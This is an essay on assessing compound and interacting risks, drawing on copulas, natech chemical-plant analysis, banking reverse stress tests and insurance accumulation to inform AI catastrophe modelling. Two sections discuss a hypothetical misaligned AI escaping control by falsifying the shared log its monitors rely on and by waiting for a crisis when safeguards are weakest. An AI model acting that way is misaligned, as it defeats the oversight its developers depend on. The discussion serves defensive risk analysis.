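The t copula is also often criticised for using one degrees-of-freedom parameter for every pair of risks (Luo and Shevchenko, 2007). Each pair can have its own correlation, but with more than two risks, the assessor can't change how readily misalignment and misuse reach their extremes together without also changing it for misuse and conflict. Luo and Shevchenko propose a version in which each risk has its own degrees of freedom. This is more realistic, but the assessor then has to estimate the extra parameters from the same few extreme events.

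### Joint probability and joint harm

A copula gives J and its equivalents at other levels of severity. Like a cross-impact matrix, it does not show how much worse two failures are together.

Suppose the severe failures in the last table, each with a 0.1% chance, carry the same risks of catastrophe as before: 5% for one alone and 40% for both. The additive prediction is 1 in 10,000. Double failures add another 0.3 in 10,000 with the Gaussian copula and 0.9 in 10,000 with the t copula. If the contrast were zero, they would add nothing with either copula, so choosing the right one is worth the effort only if there is some reason to think the combination is especially dangerous.

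Credit modellers learned to separate how likely companies are to default together from how much lenders lose when they do. Before the crisis, they usually assumed that lenders recover 40% of what a defaulting company owes, whatever the state of the economy. Two defaults on loans of $100 each would then lose $120, twice the loss from one. After the crisis, modellers let the recovery rate fall when the economy is weak. If two companies default together in a recession and lenders recover only 20%, the loss is $160. Modellers had to add the extra $40 separately from the copula, and they had decades of bankruptcies from which to estimate roughly how much lenders recover.

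## How engineers analyse hazards that trigger one another

Safety engineers at chemical plants have to estimate joint probability and joint harm in the same calculation, because one earthquake or flood can cause several failures at once. A natech accident is a technological accident triggered by a natural hazard. *Multi-risk Approach to the QRA of Natech Scenarios* (Sorichetti, Misuri and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1995 estimate that such accidents account for up to 5% of the records in industrial accident databases.

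Engineers miss much of the danger if they assess earthquakes and plant failures separately. A seismologist can estimate how often strong earthquakes hit a site, and a plant engineer can estimate how often a tank leaks or a fire pump fails in normal operation. But an earthquake can break several tanks, cut the power to the pumps and block the roads within a minute. Engineers who rely on failure rates from normal operation treat these events as unrelated.

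### From one earthquake to the total risk

*The Effect of Safety Barrier Degradation on the Severity of Primary Natech* (Misuri, Ricci and colleagues, 2023) works through an example with a layout derived from a real plant, containing four gasoline tanks, two ammonia vessels and one propane vessel.

Engineers start with how often the natural event happens and how severe it is. Their reference earthquake happens once in 500 years on average and shakes the ground at half the acceleration of gravity (0.5g).

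Next they estimate the chance of damage for each type of equipment, using a damage curve. For the gasoline tanks, the curve is

$$P(\text{rupture}) = \Phi(5.51 + 1.34 \ln a - 5)$$

where a is the peak ground acceleration in g and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At 0.5g, a tank has a 33.8% chance of rupturing. At 0.25g the chance would be 8.9%, and at 1g nearly 70%. The pressurised vessels have a different curve, which gives a 10.1% chance of a leak at 0.5g.

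The third step is to work out which releases happen together. Misuri and colleagues treat the vessels as independent *given* the earthquake, so all four tanks rupture in 0.338⁴ = 1.3% of such earthquakes, or about once in 38,000 years. If we ignored the common cause and multiplied the four tanks' annual rupture probabilities, each about 1 in 1,500, we would get once in about five trillion years. That frequency is too low by a factor of 125 million because it requires a separate 1-in-500-year earthquake for each tank.

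The calculation still assumes that, in an earthquake, each tank ruptures independently of the others. Four tanks of the same design on the same soil may share weaknesses, and if they shared all of them, they would rupture together in 33.8% of earthquakes instead of 1.3%.

The number of combinations also grows quickly. If each of the seven vessels either survives or breaks, there are 127 combinations with at least one failure. But a spill can stay contained or spread, and it can burn, explode or disperse harmlessly. Counting these outcomes separately gives more than 1.5 million combinations.

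The assessor then estimates the consequences of each credible combination, such as how far heat or toxic gas would reach. Finally, the assessor multiplies the probability of each combination by the frequency of the earthquake and adds up the results. This gives the risk to a person at each location and the expected number of deaths per year.

### Safeguards in the same earthquake

Earlier methods for analysing natech accidents (industrial accidents triggered by natural hazards) mostly left out safety barriers. Misuri and colleagues include them and adjust their reliability for the effects of an earthquake. For simple barriers, a rule of thumb may be enough to decide whether the barrier still works. For others, the assessor can adjust the reliability by a factor taken from a survey of experts. Complex systems need a fault tree, in which the assessor sets the failure probability to 100% for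 every component the earthquake would disable, then recalculates the probability that the whole system fails.

The foam system, which covers burning or evaporating gasoline, needed a fault tree. In that fault tree, the system has no chance of working, because its electric pumps would lose power and rubble could stop operators from reaching leaking pipes.

| Safeguard | Chance of failure on an ordinary day | Chance of failure after the earthquake |
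|---|---|---|
| Catch basin around a gasoline tank | 0.1% | 50% |
| Foam system | 5.1% | 100% |
| Water curtain against escaping gas | 4.3% | 14.4% |

On an ordinary day, the basin and the foam system would both fail in about one spill in 20,000. After the earthquake, they both fail in half of all spills. Both would fail in 2.6% of spills if the earthquake damaged only the basin, and in 0.1% if it damaged only the foam system. The interaction contrast for an uncontrolled spill is therefore about 47 percentage points. The foam system's ordinary failure probability includes a 5% beta factor for shared causes, but that covers faults shared by parts of the foam system, not an earthquake that also cracks the basin.

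An assessment that uses ordinary failure rates can leave out the worst accidents. Some EU countries treat scenarios rarer than one in 100 million per year as not credible, so companies omit them from their safety reports. With ordinary barrier performance, an uncontained gasoline fire at full intensity has a frequency of six in ten billion per year for each tank, which is below this limit. With the damaged barriers, it is almost 10,000 times as likely and well above the limit.

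Accounting for the damaged barriers had a much smaller effect on expected deaths, raising them by a factor of 1.3. Removing every barrier would have raised them only about threefold, which limits how much difference partial damage could make. An assessor who finds that a disaster would disable a safeguard still has to ask how much harm the safeguard was preventing.

### Risk with and without the natural trigger

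Sorichetti and colleagues calculate the risk for an invented plant in Italy with two gasoline tanks and two propane vessels. Their calculation covers the same type of earthquake, a flood two metres deep that happens once in 200 years, and lightning.

| Causes included | Expected deaths per year | Compared with ordinary accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accidents only | 0.000285 | 1 |
| Adding lightning | 0.0627 | 220 times |
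| Adding earthquakes | 0.0692 | 243 times |
| Adding floods | 0.117 | 410 times |

An assessment of ordinary accidents alone would predict one death in about 3,500 years. Including all three natural hazards raises the predicted rate to one death every eight or nine years. The size of the increase depends heavily on the damage models. For example, the flood model implies that the propane vessels are certain to fail.

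Most of the 410 could come from adding causes of accidents that the first row leaves out, just as a study of road deaths would find more if it started counting motorcycles. It therefore shouldn't be cited as evidence of superadditivity. The factor of 1.3 in the other case study is closer to an interaction, because the earthquake and the plant stay the same and only the state of the barriers changes.

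Sorichetti and colleagues also assess the three natural hazards one at a time, so their method doesn't cover a storm that brings both lightning and a flood, where a tank catches fire while the site is under water.

### Loss of power and backup at Crosby and Fukushima

In August 2017, Hurricane Harvey flooded Arkema's chemical plant in Crosby, Texas. The plant stored organic peroxides, which can decompose and catch fire if they get too warm. *Organic Peroxide Decomposition, Release, and Fire at Arkema Crosby* (2018), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), describes in detail what happened next.

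At about 2 a.m. on 28 August, the water reached the main transformers and every building lost power. The backup generators started, but workers had to turn them off as the water rose. The flood also disabled the liquid nitrogen system meant for emergency cooling. Workers moved the peroxides into nine refrigerated trailers but couldn't get three of them to high ground. Those three lost refrigeration and burned, and emergency responders later burned the other six deliberately because nobody could safely check them.

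Arkema had analysed the loss of power in 2013. It judged the risk intolerable without safeguards but tolerable with them, after giving them four "credits": two for the generators, one for the nitrogen and one for moving the peroxides. In this type of analysis, a credit usually means a tenfold reduction in risk, so four credits imply that all the safeguards fail in one power cut out of 10,000. If the power fails three times a decade, that means one fire in about 33,000 years. But if a flood that knocks out the power and every safeguard comes once in 1,000 years, floods alone would cause fires about 33 times as often as the estimate for all power cuts.

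Arkema's guidance didn't allow credit for a safeguard that the initiating event could disable. The hazard analysis didn't apply this rule to floods because it didn't list flooding as a possible cause. In 2016 Arkema's insurer identified the flood risk in a report, but most employees at the plant seem not to have known about it. Long-serving staff couldn't remember more than two feet of water, but Hurricane Harvey brought over five feet to parts of the site.

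The CSB thinks the safeguards would probably have coped with a 100-year flood, although the nitrogen system might have failed. So the same safeguards can fail almost independently in a moderate flood but together in an extreme one. As with the copulas, data from moderate events would be misleading about extreme ones.

The hurricane also interfered with the emergency response. Officials kept a highway through the evacuation zone open because rescuers needed it to reach other flooded areas, and 21 people sought medical attention after exposure to the fumes. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* records a recommendation that Arkema make sure critical safeguards such as backup power work during extreme weather. This would protect the cooling, but rescuers would still need the highway.

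At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, an earthquake cut the connection to the power grid, and the emergency diesel generators started as planned. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded most of the generators. Three reactors melted down. Two air-cooled generators survived but couldn't supply power because the water had disabled the switchgear that connected them to the plant. A third air-cooled generator, at unit 6, survived with its connections intact, and operators used it to cool units 5 and 6.

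In recommendations reproduced in SONE's *IAEA Fukushima Report*, the International Atomic Energy Agency recommends enough independence, redundancy, diversity and protection that one hazard can't threaten every layer of defence at once. Redundancy alone would have done little at Fukushima, because another diesel generator in a flooded basement would have failed with the rest, and another air-cooled one would still have needed dry switchgear.

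### Which natural hazards affect which

Before engineers can calculate these risks, they have to identify which hazards could lead to others. In *Reviewing and visualizing the interactions of natural hazards*, Joel Gill and Bruce Malamud searched the literature for such links and identified 90 interactions among 21 hazards from six groups, including geophysical, atmospheric and space hazards. A 21-by-21 matrix has 441 cells, so they found a link in about a fifth of them.

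The matrix distinguishes two kinds of link. In a triggering relationship, the first hazard sets off the second, as when an earthquake causes a landslide. In an increased-probability relationship, the first hazard makes the second more likely, but something else has to set it off. For example, a wildfire can make a landslide more likely by stripping a hillside of plants, but the slope may not give way until it rains. The difference matters for prevention because in the second case there may be time to act between the two events.

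Gill and Malamud (2016), in *Hazard interactions and interaction networks*, extend the approach to human activity and technological disasters. They add catalysis and impedance, where one process strengthens or weakens the link between two others. For example, clearing a forest can make it easier for a storm to trigger a landslide. In an AI risk model, a race between developers might strengthen the link between a loss of control and a military crisis. A table of pairs can't show this effect because it involves three processes.

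Gill and Malamud (2012), in *Reviewing and visualising interaction relationships for natural hazards*, warn that assessing hazards singly can underestimate the overall risk. Their matrix helps find the scenarios that such assessments miss, but like a cross-impact matrix, it covers only dependence between hazards.

*A typology of compound weather and climate events* (Zscheischler et al., 2020) classifies combinations differently, into four types based on how they lead to harm. The climate examples below come from *Why research on compounding weather and climate hazards is important* by the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes, and the AI examples are hypothetical.

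| Type | Climate example | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditioned: an existing condition makes a hazard's effects worse | Heavy rain falls on wet soil | A developer loses control of a system after cutting its safety team |
| Multivariate: several factors together cause the harm | Wind, dry conditions and fuel combine in a fire | Criminals obtain a capable model while hospitals run outdated software |
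| Temporally compounding: one hazard follows another | Several cyclones hit the same region | A second cyberattack arrives before hospitals have recovered from the first |
| Spatially compounding: connected places suffer at once | The jet stream causes heatwaves and storms in different regions | One flawed model fails in many countries on the same day |

The five-state model described earlier misses some cases of the temporal type, because it allows two failures to do extra harm only while both are present. If the first cyberattack ends on Monday and the second begins on Friday, the model treats them as separate, even though the hospitals are still restoring their records. An assessor would need to add a recovery state, in which nothing is failing but the next failure would do more harm.

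### What carries over to AI

The most useful part of natech assessment for AI is the list of what each safeguard needs to work. Suppose a developer relies on an automated monitor and human reviewers, both of which use the same activity log. When the log is accurate, the monitor misses 2% of escape attempts and the reviewers miss 10%. If these failures are independent, both safeguards miss one attempt in 500. But if 5% of escape attempts involve falsifying the log, and neither safeguard works without an accurate log, both fail in 5.2% of attempts, 26 times as often.

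The developer can find the shared log without accident data by listing the data, staff, software, power supply and permissions that each safeguard needs and looking for repeated entries. Insurers do something similar when they check how many of their policies cover the same earthquake zone. Arkema could have found its problem by comparing the heights of its generators, nitrogen pipes and trailers with a flood map. The list should be detailed enough to include the equivalent of switchgear, such as the account that has permission to shut a system off.

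The step that adjusts barriers for a particular event also applies to AI risk. An assessor can assume a military crisis, mark the safeguards it would disable and recalculate the chance that the rest work. If the crisis takes senior officials away from an AI emergency, their approval shouldn't count as a safeguard in that branch. This step relies on judgement even in chemical plants. The 50% for the catch basin came from an expert survey, and the 100% for the foam system came from reasoning about pumps and rubble.

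The damage curves used for earthquakes do not transfer to AI. They rely on a common scale for ground acceleration and on comparisons of how similar tanks fared in many earthquakes. AI assessors have no agreed scale for the severity of a loss of control, and no large set of similar safeguards that have been through one. Developers also replace their models so often that a curve fitted to one generation might not apply to the next. An assessor could still choose a formula like the one for gasoline tanks, but its two coefficients would be guesses, and writing them to several decimal places would make them look like measurements.

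### Hazards that choose their moment

Natech assessment multiplies the frequency of the natural event by the chance of damage when it happens. This works because an earthquake is just as likely when the fire pumps are out for repair as when they are working. People and AI systems, however, may be able to tell when the pumps are out and wait until then to act.

Suppose, as in the earlier discussion of recovery times, that military crises begin at a rate of 2% a year and last a month on average. If an AI system escapes at a random moment, there is a 0.17% chance that it does so during a crisis. If it can wait up to a year for a crisis, the chance is about 2%, and if it can wait ten years, it is 18%. Waiting therefore makes an escape during a crisis up to 100 times as likely, even though crises are no more frequent and the safeguards are no worse. Waiting is also risky for the system, because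 its developers might discover its intentions or replace it with a newer model. Frequent replacement would therefore reduce the risk of an escape during a crisis.

An intelligent adversary also changes the value of each improvement. Suppose there are two ways to attack a system, each with a 10% chance of success. If attackers choose at random, cutting one chance to 1% lowers their average chance of success to 5.5%. If they know about the improvement, they will use the other method and still succeed 10% of the time. Raising a generator above the flood line has no such drawback, because it doesn't redirect the water to another weak point.

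Adaptation can also help the defender. Good defences may deter a terrorist from attacking, whereas a sea wall does not make a tsunami less likely. Defenders can also keep their plans secret or vary the times of their inspections, which is useful only against an adversary that tries to predict them.

Many triggers that could affect AI safeguards still occur independently of them. The timing of a solar storm or a data centre failure doesn't depend on whether the monitoring team is at work, and most military crises probably begin for reasons unrelated to the state of an AI company's safeguards. The natech method can handle these triggers as it stands, given suitable estimates. A terrorist or a misaligned system may choose to act when the defences are weakest, so the assessor should also calculate the risk at that moment. That figure will be too high if the adversary can't recognise the moment,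 but the average over all moments will be too low if it can.

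## Combined scenarios and reverse stress tests in finance and insurance

In an ordinary stress test, a bank assumes a shock, such as a recession with falling house prices, and estimates how much capital it would lose. An engineer assessing a chemical plant similarly starts with an earthquake or a flood and works forward to the damage. In a reverse stress test, the bank starts from its own failure and works backward to identify what could cause it.

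Suppose a bank could survive a recession or a major cyberattack, but not both in the same year. It would pass an ordinary stress test for each, and nobody would find the problem unless they thought to test the two together. A reverse stress test gives the bank a reason to look for that combination.

### Why regulators require reverse tests

The 2008 financial crisis exposed serious weaknesses in banks' stress tests. In response, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, issued principles for stress testing in May 2009. The Committee wrote that reverse tests should "uncover hidden risks and interactions among risks", a passage quoted in *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull, 2026). It replaced the 2009 principles with its *Stress testing principles* (2018), which are still current.

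The UK made reverse tests compulsory at about the same time. According to Finance Train's *FSA proposed changes to reverse stress testing*, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, did this because it had found that many firms' stress tests weren't robust and had too little influence on senior managers. Hamilton (2010), in *UK FSA Mandates Reverse Stress Testing in New Stress Testing Regime*, explains that the FSA counted a business model as unviable once the market lost confidence in the firm. Other companies might then refuse to trade with it, possibly long before it ran out of capital.

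The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which now supervises British banks and insurers, has kept the requirement. Under the PRA's *Reverse stress testing* (2023), firms within its scope must test their business plans "to failure". In the EU, guidelines from the European Banking Authority (EBA) cover the use of reverse tests in regular stress testing and in planning how a bank would recover from a crisis.

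### Finding the nearest failure

Many combinations of shocks could ruin a bank, but most are too far-fetched to be useful, so analysts look for the most plausible one. They usually measure plausibility by the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far a scenario is from normal conditions after allowing for correlations between the shocks.

For two stresses x and y, each measured in standard deviations from its usual level, and with correlation ρ, the distance d is given by

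$$d^2 = \frac{x^2 - 2\rho xy + y^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

With no correlation, this is ordinary straight-line distance. With a correlation of 0.5, a scenario in which both stresses rise by 2 has a distance of 2.31, while one in which x rises by 2 and y falls by 2 has a distance of 4. The second scenario is less plausible because the stresses usually move together. For any number of stresses, the distance d is given by d² = sᵀΣ⁻¹s, where s is the list of stresses and Σ is the table of their variances and covariances.

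Let x be the severity of a loss of control over AI and y the severity of a military crisis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that catastrophe follows when

$$x + y + cxy \ge 4$$

The constant c sets the interaction between the two stresses. Their effects add up if c is 0, but each stress makes the other more harmful if c is 1.

By symmetry, x equals y at the nearest failure in this example. If c is 0, then 2x = 4, so each stress is 2 and the distance with no correlation is √8, or 2.83. If c is 1, then 2x + x² = 4, so each stress is 1.24 and the distance is 1.75. The last column below assumes that both stresses follow a normal distribution.

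| Interaction (c) | Correlation | Size of each stress at the nearest failure | Distance | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.83 | 0.23% |
| 1 | 0 | 1.24 | 1.75 | 3.1% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.31 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.24 | 1.43 | 6.9% |

Correlation makes the same scenario more plausible, while interaction allows a milder scenario to cause catastrophe. Testing one stress at a time would miss the interaction completely, because with y held at zero, x must reach 4 to cause catastrophe whether c is 0 or 1.

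Holding y at zero is also unrealistic if the stresses are correlated. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) shows that a scenario is most plausible when the other factors take their expected values given the stressed one. With a correlation of 0.5, y is expected to be half of x. If c is 1, catastrophe then occurs when x reaches 1.70, and the distance falls from 4.62 to 1.70.

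Their main method reverses the problem by limiting how implausible a scenario may be and searching for the worst loss within that limit. If there is no correlation and we allow any scenario within a distance of 2, the worst total is 2.83 when c is 0 and 4.83 when c is 1, so only the second reaches the catastrophe threshold of 4.

The search needs some common-sense limits. If c is 1, the formula also predicts catastrophe when both stresses are at −3.24, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. Those values represent unusually good control of AI and unusually friendly relations between states. Hurlin and colleagues avoid such results by requiring geopolitical conditions to worsen, and they allow further constraints, for example that loans can't become safer under stress.

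There can also be more than one nearest failure. When c is −0.5, the stresses partly cancel out. If neither stress can be negative, catastrophe is then equally plausible at x = 4 with no crisis and at y = 4 with no loss of control. An analyst who reported only one of these scenarios would leave out the other, so Hurlin and colleagues recommend reporting the most plausible scenario along with those that are almost as plausible.

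### Distance is not the probability of failure

Hurlin and colleagues turn the distance into a plausibility score, which is the probability of a shock at least that far from normal. If the stresses are uncorrelated and add up, the score is 1.8%, but the probability of catastrophe is 0.23%, because most shocks of that size are in harmless directions. If c is 1, the score is 22% and the probability of catastrophe is 3.1%. They describe the score as "p-value-like" and use it to compare scenarios, which is reasonable, but reading it as the probability of catastrophe would overstate the risk by a factor of seven or eight in these cases.

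The plausibility of a given distance also depends on the assumed distribution, so the choice between the normal and t distributions matters here, as it did for copulas. Hurlin and colleagues mainly use the normal distribution but include a version with the t distribution.

The threshold in their paper also needs checking. It is meant to match a supervisory test in which a bank loses capital worth 300 basis points (3 percentage points) of its risk-weighted assets. For a bank with a capital ratio of 15%, the threshold should be 12%, but the paper's formula multiplies the starting ratio by 0.97, which gives 14.55%. A bank using the formula would therefore count far too small a loss as a failure.

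### When 110 banks designed their own disasters

The European Central Bank ran the supervisory test and published the results in *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026). The ECB set a loss of at least 300 basis points of capital and asked each of 110 banks to design a geopolitical scenario that would cause it. Banks could combine up to five triggering events but couldn't assume any new government support.

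The scenarios varied widely, and many involved wars, supply disruptions, sanctions or cyberattacks. Some banks needed much larger shocks than others to reach the target. The ECB says a bank that needed larger shocks may really be safe, or its model may not be sensitive enough to them. In the example above, a bank whose model left out an interaction of c = 1 would put its nearest failure at 2.83 instead of 1.75, so it would look safer than it is.

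Some of the weaknesses the ECB found were in how banks handled combinations. Losses of capital and shortages of cash tend to make each other worse in a crisis, but many banks' models didn't capture this well. Several projected hardly any strain on their cash despite the large loss of capital. And 86 banks listed cyberattacks among the operational disruptions in their scenarios, but such disruptions weren't among the risks that counted towards the capital target. (Some banks did include attacks on outside infrastructure through their effect on borrowers.)

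Banks also had to explain how they would respond. About 40% planned to sell assets, and 59% would suspend or cut dividends. Each plan looked reasonable by itself, but the ECB warned that such actions may work less well if many banks take them at once. For example, a bank selling loans in a crisis may find that the likely buyers are selling too.

About a quarter of the banks mentioned a conflict in the Middle East that included closing the Strait of Hormuz, a major shipping route for oil. *Crisis?* (Pielichata, 2026) criticises the exercise for missing the strait and reports that some banks focused mainly on tariffs. But the ECB had asked each bank for the scenario most relevant to it, not the most likely one, so a bank with few borrowers who depend on Gulf oil might have considered Hormuz and sensibly chosen something else. Even so, the result shows how easily an organisation working alone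 can leave out a scenario that others consider important.

### Testing a whole market at once

The Bank of England has tried to deal with the problem of everyone relying on the same buyers. Its system-wide exploratory scenario, launched in 2023, starts with a shock, like an ordinary stress test, but follows the reactions of many firms through the same markets. The Bank of England (2024) calls it the first exercise of its kind in the world. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and clearing houses (Financial Institutions News, *BoE publishes system-wide stress test results*, 2024).

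The Bank of England's *Detail on the system-wide exploratory scenario hypothetical scenario* (2023) describes a shock in which geopolitical tensions suddenly erupt, interest rates and the prices of risky assets move sharply, and the financial sector's reactions make those moves larger. Firms become less likely to pay what they owe one another, and some of this risk eventually turns into losses. The scenario also includes the default of a hedge fund.

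The main trouble was in the repo market, where firms borrow cash against government bonds. Finadium's *BoE SWES results show NBFIs struggle for repo under stress* explains that banks became more cautious, so some pension funds, hedge funds and other non-banks couldn't borrow all the cash they had expected. Hedge Fund Law Report's *Bank of England’s First System-Wide Exploratory Scenario Involved Hedge Fund Default* also reports that these firms overestimated their access to cash, although the exercise found significant resilience overall.

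Separate tests would miss this. Suppose ten funds each plan to borrow £1 billion in an emergency, and the banks are willing to lend £6 billion in total. Each fund's plan works if no other fund is in trouble, but if all ten need to borrow at once, they will be £4 billion short.

The scenario also weakened a defence that had worked before. When British government bonds crashed in September 2022, some pension schemes raised cash by selling overseas assets. Pensions Expert's *What the next gilts market shock could look like* points out that this was less useful in the exercise because the shock was global. A scheme that relied on its experience in 2022 would have overestimated its safety.

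A second exercise, on private markets, is under way with 46 participants. The AIMA's *Bank of England publishes scenario for private markets stress test* (2026) describes the scenario as deliberately very severe, with supply pressures and geopolitical disruption combining to cause a deep global recession. In the first of two rounds, firms say how they would respond. The Bank of England then tells them how others behaved and what followed, so that they can revise their answers in the second round. The Bank expects to publish the final report in 2027.

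This design would suit AI emergencies well. A developer might plan to call a government agency if it lost control of a system, and a power company might plan to call the same agency during a cyberattack. In the second round, both would learn that the agency was busy. But the organisers would still choose the starting shock, so they could test only the combinations of failures they had thought of.

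### Lloyd's scenarios

Lloyd's of London, an insurance market where groups of investors called syndicates cover large risks, has used combined scenarios for decades. It requires syndicates to estimate their losses from Realistic Disaster Scenarios, such as earthquakes, floods and terrorist attacks. In one scenario, two hurricanes hit the Atlantic coast of the United States in succession.

Two storms can cost an insurer more than twice as much as one, even if each does the same damage. Suppose each storm causes $100 million in claims, and the insurer has reinsurance (insurance for insurers) that pays for everything above $20 million per storm, up to $80 million a year. One storm costs the insurer $20 million. Two cost it $120 million, because the first uses up the reinsurance. The interaction contrast is $80 million. Many real contracts let the insurer restore its cover for an extra premium,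 which makes the contrast smaller.

Lloyd's also publishes systemic risk scenarios developed with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. In 2023 it estimated that a cyberattack on a major payments system could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, and in 2024 that a geopolitical conflict that disrupted trade could cost $14.5 trillion. If both happened, the total could be higher or lower than the sum of $18 trillion. A government at war might take longer to restore payments, which would raise the total, but a factory already closed by the war would have no more sales to lose when payments fail, which would lower it. Estimates from two separate scenarios can't show which effect is larger.

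### Accumulation

Insurers worry about accumulation, the risk that one event will trigger claims on many policies at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses for $1 million each, and each has a 1% chance of making a claim this year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay $100 million and will very rarely pay more than $130 million. If all the businesses use the same AI model and a fault in it would make them all claim at once, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion.

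The expected loss is $100 million either way, but accumulation can have worse consequences than the same losses spread over many years. If the insurer has $500 million to pay claims, it can easily cover the independent ones. After the shared fault, it fails and pays its customers only 5% of their claims, which may cause some of those customers to fail too.

Insurers can limit accumulation from hurricanes by covering buildings in different regions. This is harder with AI, because a bakery in Ohio and a law firm in London may rely on the same model. They may not know that they do if the model is built into software they bought.

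### How insurers have responded to AI

In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that three insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once. This accumulation argument would apply even if each claim were quite small.

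In January 2026, the data company Verisk made optional exclusions for generative AI available in the standard liability wording it writes for US insurers. But in 2025 a start-up called Armilla had begun offering cover, backed by Lloyd's underwriters, for companies whose AI tools perform badly.

The exclusions are only weak evidence about catastrophic risk. They show that some insurers think AI losses may be correlated, or that they don't know enough to price the coverage. Insurers may also want to avoid arguments about who is liable when a chatbot gives bad advice. Even if losses are correlated, they needn't be superadditive. An exclusion also leaves the cost of a loss with the business or its customers rather than preventing the loss.

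### A reverse stress test for AI catastrophe

A reverse stress test for AI could start from a failure short of total ruin, as the UK's rule for banks does. For example, the organisers might choose "nobody can shut down an AI system that controls essential infrastructure". If they started from human extinction, they could spend most of the exercise arguing about the final steps, even though the useful decisions would come much earlier.

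They could then proceed as follows:

1. List what would have to go wrong for the failure to happen, including each safeguard that would have to fail.
2. For each safeguard, ask what condition would disable it, and note any condition that appears more than once.
3. Look for the combination that requires the smallest departures from today's conditions.
4. Ask the developer, the government and the infrastructure company what each would do, then tell them one another's answers and ask again.
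5. Change one safeguard at a time and repeat the search, to see whether the nearest failure moves further away.

The first two steps resemble a fault tree, which also works backwards, but the third step is to find the most plausible combination instead of listing them all. It also allows for partial failures, such as a safeguard that is slow rather than absent.

The organisers must also decide how high the risk has to be for a situation to qualify, since no combination in the running example makes catastrophe certain. If the threshold is 30%, only the double failure qualifies. If it is 5%, either failure alone is enough, and the test may end before anyone considers the combination.

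Another approach, which Hurlin and colleagues describe as dominant in the research, is to ask which scenario is most likely *given* that the disaster has happened. In the version of the running example where the failures tend to coincide (J = 0.1), the double failure accounts for 80% of catastrophes and each failure alone for 10%. An assessor would want to know these shares, but she needs all the probabilities and conditional risks to calculate them.

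*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND Corporation report, uses part of this approach. It starts from human extinction and examines whether an AI system could cause it through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. The researchers thought this would be extremely difficult in each case but couldn't rule it out. They also identified capabilities the system would need, such as control over important physical systems and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. But the report treats the three threats as separate scenarios. A test of combined failures would also cover whether a smaller nuclear war and a less deadly pathogen could together cause extinction, even if neither could alone.

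Such a test could be useful without probabilities. If it showed that one missing official would disable three safeguards, a developer could appoint a deputy without knowing how often the official is away. But the developer couldn't tell from the test whether the money would be better spent protecting against something else. The ECB's test has the same limitation. Central Banking's *The ECB’s geopolitical stress test needs a price* presents an academic's argument that only a market could determine how much insurance against such a geopolitical loss should cost, and that no such market exists.

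A reverse stress test also cannot find a scenario that no participant can imagine. More teams would help if they think differently. If each team had a one-in-four chance of thinking of a particular combination, one developer's team would miss it 75% of the time, while ten independent teams would all miss it about 6% of the time.

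## Asking forecasters about combinations of failures

A reverse stress test can turn up dangerous combinations, but it doesn't show how likely they are or how much risk they carry. There are no records of such events to consult, so an assessor usually has to ask people. The running example needs seven answers:

1. How likely is a developer to lose control of a deployed system? (20%)
2. How likely is a military crisis? (20%)
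3. How likely are both at the same time? (10%)
4. How likely is a catastrophe if neither happens? (0%)
5. How likely is a catastrophe if a developer loses control but there is no crisis? (5%)
6. How likely is a catastrophe if there is a crisis but developers keep control? (5%)
7. How likely is a catastrophe if both happen? (40%)

The words "but there is no crisis" are essential. If the fifth question were only "How likely is a catastrophe if a developer loses control?", the correct answer would be 22.5%, because half of all losses of control coincide with a crisis. If the questions about both failures were worded this way, the interaction contrast would be 0.4 − 0.225 − 0.225 + 0 = −0.05 instead of 0.3. The assessor would wrongly conclude that the failures were slightly subadditive, even though every answer was correct.

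### Choosing which combinations to ask about

With n failures there are 2ⁿ scenarios, and each needs its own risk of catastrophe. Each also needs a probability, but the last one follows from the others because they sum to 100%. The total is

$$2^n + (2^n - 1) = 2^{n+1} - 1$$

That is 7 numbers for two failures, 15 for three and 63 for five. The 24 risks in the 2026 Delphi study discussed earlier would need more than 33 million.

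An assessor can rule out some combinations early, because a combination can't add more to the total risk than its own probability, and it can't be more likely than its least likely failure. If one failure has a 0.01% chance, no combination that includes it can add more than 0.01 percentage points. Among the remaining combinations, it makes sense to start with those whose failures would disable the same safeguard.

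Asking only about single failures and pairs would reduce the number of estimates forecasters make for five failures from 63 to 31, but it would leave out combinations of three or more failures, which can be the most dangerous.

Ranking failures by how dangerous each is alone also works badly. In the earlier example where a crisis disables the emergency response, the crisis would rank last because it causes no catastrophes by itself. Ranking failures by the risk of catastrophe when each is present, whether or not other failures are present too, works better. Even then, an assessor could miss a failure that is dangerous only alongside something rare.

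### The conditional trees study

The most detailed attempt to find good questions about AI catastrophe is *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). FRI interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each. It first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as in the XPT. It then asked for events that would greatly change that estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening. Most people named one event for each of three successive dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. The result is a conditional tree, a simplified Bayesian network that leads from near-term events to extinction.

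FRI staff turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The researchers chose a shorter list based on these answers and on rankings from colleagues who knew the experts' views. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. Eleven experts also answered questions, but only four to six answered each one.

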